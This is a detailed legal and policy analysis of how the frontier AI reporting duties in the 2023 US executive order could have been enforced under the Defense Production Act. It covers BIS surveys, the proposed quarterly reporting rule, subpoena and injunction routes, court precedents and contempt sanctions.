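# How the frontier AI reporting duties in the 2023 US executive order could be enforced

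## What the 2023 order required and the law behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave federal agencies tasks such as writing standards, publishing studies and running pilot projects, but Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to make private companies report on the largest AI models and on the computing clusters that could train them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the statute behind the reporting duties, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, is still in force.

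An executive order can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* identifies the president's authority as the central legal question about section 4.2(a). Biden relied on the DPA, a Korean War law that lets the president direct, fund and question private industry for national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose.

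### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. They applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them, so a company could owe a report before it had trained anything. Companies had to keep reporting on an ongoing basis.

Developers had to report on three matters. The first was their current and planned work on training such models, including the physical and digital security that protected training from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds to an input, and how the holder protected them. The government wanted this information because anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. The third was the results of red-team testing,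 meaning structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in a model, and whatever the company had done in response.

For the red-team results, the order relied on testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run in four areas:

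- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, obtain or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and build attacks on them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted." It did not require companies to run any tests, and it set no passing score. A developer would have had to report results on biological weapons, for example, only if it had tested whether its model could help with them.

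Under a separate duty, any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. This duty applied whether or not they had a model, so it could cover a cloud provider or an investor with a data center.

Commerce restated the developers' duties a little more broadly than the order did. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that collected the reports, listed a fourth item that is not in the order's list: other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities and risks that concerned national security.

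### Which models and clusters counted

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), that had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many different contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help making a pathogen.

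Nobody can apply that definition with confidence before testing a model, but the duties began earlier. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. In the meantime, it set three numerical thresholds, counted in operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic such as one multiplication.

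- **Training runs: more than 10^26 operations.** OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 took 3.14 × 10^23 by the figure Morrison Foerster cited, about 318 times less.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data: more than 10^23 operations.** This is a thousandth of the general threshold and roughly a third of what GPT-3 took.
- **Computing clusters: a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second,** in one data center, with links between the machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. This works out at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip in 2023, at 1,979 trillion operations per second each.

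A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running continuously at its theoretical peak, would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of peak speed. The H100 chip count is also approximate, because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the order did not specify a precision.

An administration official said at a briefing on the order that models then on the market fell below the training threshold and that the next generation of leading models would probably cross it, according to a *Time* report that the law firm Morrison Foerster cited. The firm expected some developers to build models just under the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in US export controls.

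The thresholds applied to "any model" above a given amount of computing, but the reports concerned dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster read this to mean that any model over the threshold must count as dual-use. That is plausible for a general model at 10^26 operations, but less so for the biological threshold, since a model trained mostly on gene or protein sequences may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and little use outside biology. A company with such a model could have exceeded the threshold without meeting the definition, which would have given it some room to argue over whether it owed a report.

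### Reporting without a license

Section 4.2(a) only required companies to "provide" information about models and "report" clusters. They did not need the government's approval to start a training run or release a model, and the section gave no official the power to reject a report, order changes or stop a release. It also did not specify what Commerce should do if a company's own tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon.

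The order also contained no penalty. It said the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, so a company's legal duty depended on what Commerce then demanded and on the statute that backed the demand. The policy database AGORA classes the order as applying mainly to government, which fits the order as a whole. Morrison Foerster stressed its direct obligations on private actors, a description that suits the practical aim of the reporting section.

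The 2023 order made reporting mandatory but did not require a license. Its successor in this field, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, requires less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the newer order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models and also do not require licenses.

### The Defense Production Act

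The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally had seven titles. It gave the Truman administration wide control over the wartime economy, including power to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Under Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other customers, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as national defense requires. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee, gives recent examples. In April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. After the hurricanes of 2017, the federal disaster agency issued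 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for needs including housing and electrical repairs. One limit on these powers is that the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.

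Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, commit to purchases, pay subsidies and install equipment in private factories to build up domestic supplies of things national defense needs. The president must normally first determine, personally, that the item is essential, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that the chosen method is the most practical one available. A current example is the Trump administration's plan in October 2026 to spend DPA funds on raising the output of oil refineries, which CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

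Title VII, which contains the act's general provisions, defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programs. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defense against related antitrust claims. Section 705, also in this title, lets the government demand information from "any person" to administer the act, and expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for national defense. President Barack Obama delegated that power to Commerce in 2012, and Commerce passed it on to BIS, which had used it for years to survey manufacturers.

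Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done at least 53 times by 2025, by Levin's count. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Section 705, which contains the power to demand information, is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from the expiry date. A stopgap funding measure moves that date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the text that the Senate Appropriations Committee released as *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the measure was signed on September 2. A pending House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization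 Act of 2026*, would extend the act by five years. If Congress does nothing by December 11, section 705 will lapse.

### Why the drafters used Title VII

The order cited the DPA as a whole without naming a title, and BIS later identified section 705, in Title VII, as the source of its authority. Little else in the act would have served the drafters' purpose. Title I lets the government direct the supply of goods and services, and Title III lets it provide financial support. Title VII lets it require information from companies, including those that have no government contract and have never asked for a subsidy, without a declared emergency. In the same part of the order, Biden invoked emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks for a separate plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. He did not invoke an emergency for the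 domestic reporting duties.

However, section 705 requires that the information serve the DPA, which is about the capacity of American industry to supply national defense. This explains the otherwise odd purpose that opens section 4.2(a), "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI." The drafters described AI as something the country had to be able to count on, much as an earlier order might have described steel or aircraft parts.

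In its 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would soon need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether hostile actors could steal, disable or manipulate them. BIS justified asking about dangerous capabilities by saying that the defense industry also had to prepare for adversaries who would use such models.

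The argument is strongest for reliability and security, since a military buyer needs to know about both. It is weaker when applied to tests for biological weapons or self-replication, which measure a model's danger to the public more than its reliability for the Pentagon. BIS linked these tests to defense by saying the results would show whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter the danger.

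### Dates

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs the order, and Commerce's 90 days begin.
- **January 26, 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning large models, two days before the deadline.
- **September 11, 2024:** BIS proposes a rule that would turn the one-time survey into quarterly reports.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office, before BIS has made the rule final.

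For a little under a year, some developers faced a federal demand for information backed by a 1950 statute. What could the government have done to a company that refused to answer? If a company reported that its model was dangerous, what could the government have done about the model?

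## From the order to a demand a company had to answer

The reporting section of Executive Order 14110 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, but it placed no duty on the companies themselves. A developer had to report only after Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent it a survey. To bind every company above the thresholds, including those it had not surveyed, BIS would have needed to issue a final rule, which it never did.

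### The power in section 705(a)

A BIS survey gets its legal force from section 705(a) of the DPA, found in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. That section authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." A regulation binds everyone who fits its description, while a subpoena is a court-enforceable demand on a named person. A survey letter is neither, so its authority has to come from the words "or otherwise."

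Besides sending questionnaires, the president may use this power to inspect people's books, premises and property, require them to keep records, and take their testimony under oath. The information has to be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the act, but the section leaves that judgment to the president's discretion. On paper, Commerce could have sent inspectors to a data center or questioned an engineer under oath about a test that went badly, but the 2023 order called only for "information, reports, or records."

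In December 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of the country's industrial base. Commerce had been running such studies since the mid-1980s, so the amendment mostly removed doubt about an existing practice. BIS quoted that sentence when it explained its authority over AI developers, though a company could have disputed whether testing an AI model for biological weapons risks belongs in a study of industrial capability.

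The act is due to expire on December 11, but section 705(a) gives the president the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." If Congress lets the act lapse, the government could cite the two extra years and a company could cite the expiry clause, which covers section 705. It would then be unclear at first whether BIS could still send surveys.

### From the president to BIS

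The statute gives the power to the president alone, and BIS holds it through Executive Order 13603, Obama's 2012 delegation. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore have surveyed AI developers without Biden's 2023 order. Revoking that order removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to collect them.

BIS had plenty of experience with surveys, having conducted nearly 100 surveys and assessments since 1986 on subjects from rocket propulsion to healthcare products, according to its *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*, an information sheet for about 1,000 chip industry organizations. For most of that time it worked from internal policies, before publishing its procedures in the Federal Register (2015) as 15 CFR Part 702. The rule took effect that August and was in place when the AI survey went out.

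### Two conditions on any demand

Congress limited the president's power to demand information. Under section 705(a), a competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Section 702.2 of the regulations implements these conditions by barring BIS from sending a survey unless it has established the scope and purpose, these are consistent with its authority under the DPA, and the questions do not duplicate good data "already available to BIS."

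Those last two words loosen the statute a little. BIS explained in 2015 that it may ask for information another agency holds if BIS cannot get it. The practical reason is that some agencies are not allowed to share what they collect. The Census Bureau, for example, cannot by law release information on specific companies. Suppose the Energy Department had tested a developer's model for knowledge of nuclear weapons and kept the results to itself. BIS could have asked the developer for them under its own regulation, but the developer could have replied that, in the statute's terms, a federal agency already had the data.

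BIS's own staff decide whether a survey meets the conditions. Part 702 has no procedure for a recipient to contest the survey's scope or duplication before its answer is due.

### What a recipient had to do

Under section 702.4, anyone who receives a survey must return a "complete and adequate response" by the date in the cover letter. Totals are not adequate where BIS asked for specifics, so a developer asked for the results of each biological test could not have replied that its models performed acceptably overall. BIS can send back an inadequate response and set a new date. A typical survey also requires a company official to certify that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

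BIS may excuse a recipient on several grounds, and some of them fit the AI industry in awkward ways:

- the recipient has no physical presence of any kind in the United States, which would cover many foreign developers;
- it has no connection, direct or indirect, with the subject of the survey;
- it stopped doing business more than 12 months before the survey arrived;
- it has been in business for less than a year, which could describe a new laboratory with a great deal of money and a training run already under way;
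- answering would be impractical or would take an undue amount of time.

The recipient has to apply for any of these with supporting documents, and BIS decides whether to grant the request. Applying does not suspend the original deadline, so a company that asks for an exemption or for more time has to keep working to meet it. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and BIS grants them only to companies making reasonable progress.

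Companies cannot use private confidentiality agreements to avoid answering, because under the regulation the duty to answer "supersedes any private agreement." This matters more for AI developers than for most manufacturers. A developer may have promised secrecy to the cloud company that rents it chips, or to an outside firm that tested its model for dangerous abilities, but the developer would still have had to give BIS what it requested. The duty applied however a developer was organized, because the regulations cover nonprofits, universities and "any other organized group of persons." BIS still reprints these rules for the companies it surveys, under a notice that they must respond.

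### The control number

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 also requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before putting a set of questions to the public. OMB assigns each approved form a control number. If the form does not display a currently valid number, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it. Had the number been missing from the January 2024 survey, every company that received it could have declined to answer without penalty.

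BIS keeps a standing approval, number 0694-0119, for industrial base surveys of all kinds, because applying separately for each one could take a considerable time. That probably helped it meet the order's 90-day deadline. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the statement supporting BIS's 2025 request to renew the approval, lists five surveys the bureau ran under the number since the previous renewal, including a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment." This is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. The list gives no dates, but that was the only survey of AI developers BIS described in its September 2024 proposed rule. BIS planned to use 0694-0119 for the quarterly reports as well.

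A company could have argued that the standing approval did not cover questions such as whether a model could help make a pathogen, though the argument looks weak. Such questions are very different from the surveys BIS describes in its applications to OMB, which mostly cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, with "a few non-standard questions" in some of them. But BIS wrote in 2015 that OMB reviews every survey before it goes out. The act's protection also depends on whether the form displays a valid number, and displaying one is much easier than making a questionnaire fit its category.

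### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent the survey on January 26, 2024. That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make technology companies report models trained with large amounts of computing power, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project described the authority as already being used to "compel" developers to report information, especially safety test results. Outsiders learned little about how the government was doing this until September, when BIS mentioned the survey in its proposed rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) then concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to a mandatory survey.

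The White House had also mentioned reports on large computing clusters, and a developer with its own cluster could have covered both its models and its cluster in one response. BIS described the recipients as companies that were developing large models or planning to. That description doesn't include companies that owned a large cluster but built no models, although the 2023 order called for reports from them too.

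Some clues to the survey's questions come from a comment on the proposed rule by a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Its letter refers to a set of benchmarks for general performance and to questions about dangerous-capability evaluations. SIIA also wanted BIS to put less weight on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether it had the right safeguards in place. It objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit to deploy, which suggests that BIS had asked about their role in such decisions. If so, BIS asked how companies acted on test results as well as what the results were. The order gave some basis for this, since it required developers to describe the measures they had taken in response to red-team tests.

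BIS's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this a "pilot survey," but the proposed rule described it as mandatory. The survey still fell short of the order, which required reporting "on an ongoing basis," because it was a single exercise. A developer that had answered and then trained a new model that summer owed no report on the new model until BIS asked again. BIS could have asked again at any time, because Part 702 covers any "other request for information" as well as surveys. But before each request, someone at BIS would have had to know there was something new to ask about.

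### The proposed rule

The rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 would have reversed the sequence. Under a new section 702.7, the company would write first and BIS would reply with questions. The timetable was:

- **Quarterly notice:** an email by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, covering any activity above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months;
- **30 days** to answer the questions BIS sent in reply;
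- **14 days** to correct an incomplete notice or answer, as many times as BIS found it incomplete;
- **7 days** to answer further questions that clarified those responses, with extensions on request.

A company that no longer had anything above the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

This timetable would have worked for a run planned well ahead. A company that decided in May to start training on December 1 would have told BIS by July 15 and answered detailed questions by about mid-August. The law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* that this would give the government advance notice of activities whose export to China it might want to restrict. But if a company planned a run quickly, deciding on July 16 and starting on August 1, its first notice would have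 been due on October 15 and its answers in mid-November at the earliest, more than three months into training.

The proposal also revised the thresholds. The duty to send a notice would have depended on computing power alone, so a company could no longer have skipped it by arguing that its model did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had a much lower threshold, to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and specified that companies should measure performance "without sparsity," meaning without a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline speed for its H100 chip relies on that shortcut. Without it, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to cross the threshold, twice as many as the headline speed implies.

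BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." The lower bound of zero is strange because BIS had surveyed the likely candidates eight months earlier, although it also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, compared with about 11 hours for an ordinary BIS survey.

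Industry groups thought even the 333-hour estimate was too low. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted to report only once or twice a year, and CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Their complaint about the burden is easier to accept than their remedy, because with annual notices a developer could have planned, trained and released a model before BIS received any report on it.

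CCIA had a better point about the word "training." BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the later fine-tuning that shapes the model's behavior. The proposal left unclear whether a company should add the computing used in those later stages to the original run or count each stage as a separate run. A developer close to 10^26 operations could have chosen the interpretation that kept it below the reporting threshold.

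### Companies with no test results

The order covered only the results of tests that a company had already run. The proposed regulation would not have changed this, since BIS would have asked for a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing." A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon could have truthfully reported no results.

A company that had run no tests would still have had to answer. A blank response would have been incomplete under section 702.4, and a false "none" would have been treated differently from a true one. BIS could have followed up on a true "none", because the proposed rule let it ask for other information about safety and reliability, presumably including why the company had run no tests. But BIS could not easily have ordered the company to start testing. Section 705(a) covers obtaining information, reports and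 records, and it is hard to read that as a power to make a company run tests so that it has something to report.

This creates a bad incentive, since a developer has findings to disclose only if it was careful enough to collect them. It is less clear how much this mattered in 2024. SIIA's letter refers to companies that had already adopted their own safety frameworks and used outside evaluators, and these had results to disclose. The gap was widest for a newcomer that could afford a very large training run but had no testing program.

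### Developers BIS had not found

Companies that received the January 2024 survey had to answer it. A developer that BIS had failed to identify had no legal duty to come forward, because the order did not directly impose one and no final rule existed.

The proposed rule would have closed that gap on paper by requiring a notice from every American company, and anyone else in the United States, above the thresholds. One loophole would have remained. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a cluster, but BIS's draft covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. BIS evidently meant to reach existing clusters too, but a company that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report.

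Even if the rule had been perfectly written, BIS would have depended on companies to recognize that they were covered and say so. As a partial remedy, the *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a voluntary channel through which employees and third parties could report to BIS, even if the company itself had not.

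BIS already had a stronger tool in its regulations, which let it survey anyone likely to hold relevant information, including a supplier several transactions removed from the product it is studying. The regulations give a request for a list of customers who order a particular item as an example of a survey question. Very large training runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and few companies sell or rent that many. BIS could have asked those companies to name their largest customers, and a confidentiality clause in the sales contract would not have excused them from answering. Neither the order nor the proposed rule called for this.

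Any such search would have needed staff, and BIS (2024) asked Congress that March for $5.6 million and three new posts to carry out section 4.2. About $4.8 million would go to outside services. BIS warned that it would otherwise be "unable to implement" the section in the 2025 fiscal year. The same request proposed cutting $3.9 million from the contracts behind its other section 705 surveys, including contract work on getting companies to respond.

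## Subpoenas, court orders and contempt

BIS could not fine a company for ignoring a survey. It could press the company to answer, but if the company still refused, the government had to persuade a federal judge to order a response. Prosecutors could also charge a company that deliberately refused, but a conviction would not produce the report, so a government that wanted the information would normally have sought the court order first.

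### From a missed deadline to a judge

That route comes from section 705(a) of the DPA and from section 702.5(a) of the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register in 2015. It has five steps:

1. The company misses the deadline, or BIS rejects its response as inadequate.
2. BIS may issue a subpoena for the information in the survey.
3. If the company refuses to obey, the government may apply to a federal district court.
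4. The judge may order the company to comply.
5. If the company disobeys the judge, the court can hold it in contempt.

BIS controls only the second step. Under section 706(b), as it stands in the U.S. Code, all litigation under the act is subject to the "supervision and control of the Attorney General." Lawyers answering to the Justice Department would therefore have had to file and argue the application. BIS could ask them to act but could not go to court on its own. Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a deadline for any of the government's steps.

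The Justice Department would have had a wide choice of courts. It can apply in any district where the company "is found or resides or transacts business," and a developer with paying customers in every state arguably transacts business in all of them. Subpoena recipients have some protections. Witnesses may bring a lawyer and keep their own record of their testimony, and a company can keep its original documents on its premises if it supplies certified copies.

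Disobeying a subpoena carries no contempt penalty until a judge has ordered compliance, as Chief Justice Harlan Stone noted in the Supreme Court's *Cudahy Packing Co. v. Holland* (1942). He added that many people obey anyway because they do not know their rights, respect an official command or would rather not litigate. A large AI developer has lawyers who know its rights, so of these reasons, reluctance to litigate would probably have mattered most.

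The regulation also does not match the statute. Section 705(a) lets a judge enforce a subpoena by ordering someone to testify or produce documents. Section 702.5(a) describes an order to "submit the completed survey," but a company that has not filled in the survey has no such document to produce. A developer could have argued that a subpoena cannot make it write new answers. BIS could have avoided the problem by demanding the existing test reports and computing records and questioning an engineer about them under oath, which many companies would have found worse than filling in the survey.

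### What a judge checks

A judge asked to enforce a subpoena does not decide whether the company has broken the law. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher resisted a Labor Department subpoena on the ground that the federal wage law did not cover it. The Supreme Court held that the department could enforce the subpoena without first proving that the law applied, because Congress had left that question to the agency during the investigation. *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) sets the usual test: the inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, requires that the agency have a legitimate purpose, ask relevant questions, not already have the information, and have followed its own procedures.

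These tests favor the government. If a developer had refused to answer because its training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold, a judge following the reasoning in *Oklahoma Press* could have ordered it to produce its computing records before considering the argument about the threshold.

Courts took the same approach to section 705 in the early 1950s, when the DPA still authorized price controls and the Office of Price Stabilization used the section to inspect dealers' records. In *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (1952), a company refused to show inspectors its sales invoices, calling the demand a fishing expedition and saying the agency could get the information from others in the trade. The judge ordered it to produce the invoices, reasoning that the company held the only complete source and that the agency had checked for data in government hands. By the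 same logic, an AI developer could not have escaped a subpoena by telling BIS to ask its cloud provider.

*Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953) matters more for AI companies because it was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Price inspectors had spent about ten days examining a Seattle car dealer's records when they asked to microfilm them. The dealer refused any further inspection, and the agency issued a subpoena the next day.

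One of the dealer's complaints concerned the statutory requirement that an official define an inquiry's scope and purpose. An official had done so on an internal form, but so broadly that the definition covered every new car the dealer had sold. The court agreed that the definition was broad but accepted it, because investigators facing complex rules could not know in advance what violations they would find. It also held that the agency did not have to show the dealer the form. The requirement exists to make officials think before they investigate, so BIS would have had to define the scope of its AI survey but would not have needed the developer's agreement.

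The dealer also argued that its repair and labor costs had nothing to do with price ceilings. The court found "some plausibility" in this but ordered the dealer to produce the records because the facts might matter. A developer could have expected a similar response if it objected that questions about biological weapons tests had little to do with industrial capacity.

Judges can narrow a subpoena as well as enforce or reject it. In the Seattle case, the trial judge made the agency inspect the records at the dealership and barred it from microfilming them. A judge in an AI case could have ordered answers about computing power and security while striking a question that went too far.

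The Ninth Circuit ruling is old, but later courts have continued to cite it, including the federal appeals court in Washington in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977). A more serious limit is that the price-control cases concerned sales records that regulations already required businesses to keep, while no comparable rule required AI developers to keep test results. A court would probably still have enforced a well-drafted subpoena for existing records, but the developer would have had more grounds to object than the car dealer did.

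### An injunction without a subpoena

Section 706 gives the government a second way to go to court. Under section 706(a), the government can ask a court to forbid a violation or order compliance when the president believes that someone has violated the act or is about to. It does not have to post the bond that a party seeking a temporary injunction usually provides as security in case the court later finds the injunction was wrong. Section 706(b) also lets courts enforce any duty created by a regulation under the act. Because section 702.4 of the BIS regulations requires a complete answer to a survey, a judge could have ordered a developer to fill it in. Such an order would have avoided the argument that a subpoena reaches only existing documents and testimony.

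The government used this route in *Wockner v. United States* (1954), another case about a Seattle car dealer. It went to court with only an "inspection authorization," a written demand to see records, and no subpoena. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order enforcing the demand under section 706(b). The same court had reached a similar result under the Second World War price law in *Porter v. Gantner & Mattern Co* (1946), where a trial judge had wrongly concluded he had no power to enforce an inspection demand.

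Judges may have some discretion to refuse an injunction under section 706(a), even though it says a court order "shall be granted" once the government shows a violation. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted very similar words in the wartime price law as leaving judges that discretion. The defendant, a department store, had made pricing mistakes in good faith and corrected them. A developer that answered late and promised to be on time in future might have avoided an injunction in the same way, but one that refused outright would have had little claim to leniency.

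Because of the phrase "about to", if a developer had announced in June that it would not answer a survey due in July, the Justice Department could have applied to a court before the deadline.

But the injunction could have compelled only the report that the law required. Releasing a model did not violate the reporting duties, even if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a weapon. The government could have asked a judge to set a deadline for the report, but the reporting duties gave it no basis for asking the judge to stop a release before then. If the developer had defied the order, a judge might conceivably have barred the release until the report arrived, as a sanction for contempt. That bar would have ended once the developer filed a complete report, whatever the report revealed about the model.

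### Whether BIS had the subpoena power

The president's section 705 powers reached BIS through *Executive Order 13603* (2012), but its text leaves some doubt about whether those powers included authority to issue subpoenas for surveys.

Section 802(a) of the 2012 order gives agency heads the president's Title VII powers "in carrying out the delegated authorities under the Act and this order." Section 802(b) adds that these powers "shall include" the subpoena power for Part II of the order, on priorities and allocations; Part III, on expanding production; section 702, on an annual report about side deals in arms sales; and the Treasury's work on foreign investment. BIS bases its surveys on section 104, which directs Commerce to analyze the industrial base. Section 104 is in Part I, which section 802(b) does not list.

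A company would have argued that if section 802(a) had already delegated the subpoena power for every purpose, President Obama would have had no reason to list particular parts of the order. The company could also have cited *Cudahy*, in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a subpoena signed by a regional official because Congress had given the power only to the head of the agency. The Court wrote that unlimited authority to delegate the subpoena power "is not lightly to be inferred."

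The government would have started its reply with the word "include," which usually introduces examples. BIS read the same word that way in 2015, when it expanded the statute's definition of "person" to cover federal agencies. Section 802(c) also lists the Title VII powers that the order holds back, and subpoenas for industry studies are not among them.

Government lawyers would also have had useful precedents. In *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), the Supreme Court let a price administrator delegate the signing of subpoenas, partly because Congress had given the administrator broad power to make rules. Section 704 of the U.S. Code version of the DPA gives the president a similar power. In *Allen v. Grand Central Aircraft Co.* (1954), the Court traced the president's authority to delegate the enforcement of wage controls to sections 703 and 705 of the DPA. These cases make it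 fairly clear that a president can delegate the subpoena power, but they do not settle whether Obama delegated it for surveys under section 104.

The 2023 order probably helped the government while it was in force. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports under the DPA as a whole, which a court could have treated as a new delegation of whatever powers the task required. That argument ended when Trump revoked the order, so the doubt would be greater for an AI survey that BIS sent today. Trump amended the 2012 order in March 2026 through *Executive Order No. 14391* (2026), but the changes described in the law firm Covington's analysis, *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), concern energy, not subpoenas.

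The government's reading seems somewhat better, though a company that refused would have had a respectable argument. Winning would have gained the company little beyond delay. The Justice Department could have skipped the subpoena and sued under section 706 to enforce the duty to answer the survey, as it did with the inspection demand in *Wockner*. BIS could also have tied a new subpoena to Part II of the 2012 order, which lets Commerce set priorities for materials and services that no other department covers, probably including AI chips. The president could also have amended section 802(b) by adding a sentence.

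### Contempt

The $10,000 maximum fine in section 705 applies to criminal convictions for willfully failing to comply. It does not limit the penalty for disobeying a court order, because section 705(a) lets the court punish a company's disobedience as contempt and does not specify an amount.

Civil contempt aims to force compliance, typically through a fine that grows each day until the company obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance and gives the accused many of the protections of a criminal trial. For a missing report, the government would mainly have wanted civil contempt. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court told judges setting such fines to consider the harm from continued defiance, the defendant's resources and whether the sanction would work. A fine that would ruin a small manufacturer might be far too low for a company that spends hundreds of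 millions of dollars on a training run.

Contempt fines can rise quickly. In 2023, a federal judge in Washington imposed a fine of $50,000 a day, doubling daily, after Twitter delayed handing over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. A 15-day delay would have brought the total to more than $1.6 billion. A judge enforcing a DPA order rather than a warrant would have had the same kind of contempt power.

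Judges can also direct orders at individuals. The order in *Westside Ford* required the dealership's president, Ralph Malone, to produce the records. A similar order to an AI company's chief executive would have exposed that person to contempt sanctions, including possible jail, until the company complied.

However, a court cannot use contempt to force a party to do the impossible. A developer that had never tested its model for biological weapons risks could not have been held in contempt for failing to hand over results, as long as it truthfully told the court that none existed.

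### A refusal in July 2024

If BIS had sent a developer a follow-up survey due on July 15, 2024, and the developer had refused in writing to answer, how soon could a judge have forced it to?

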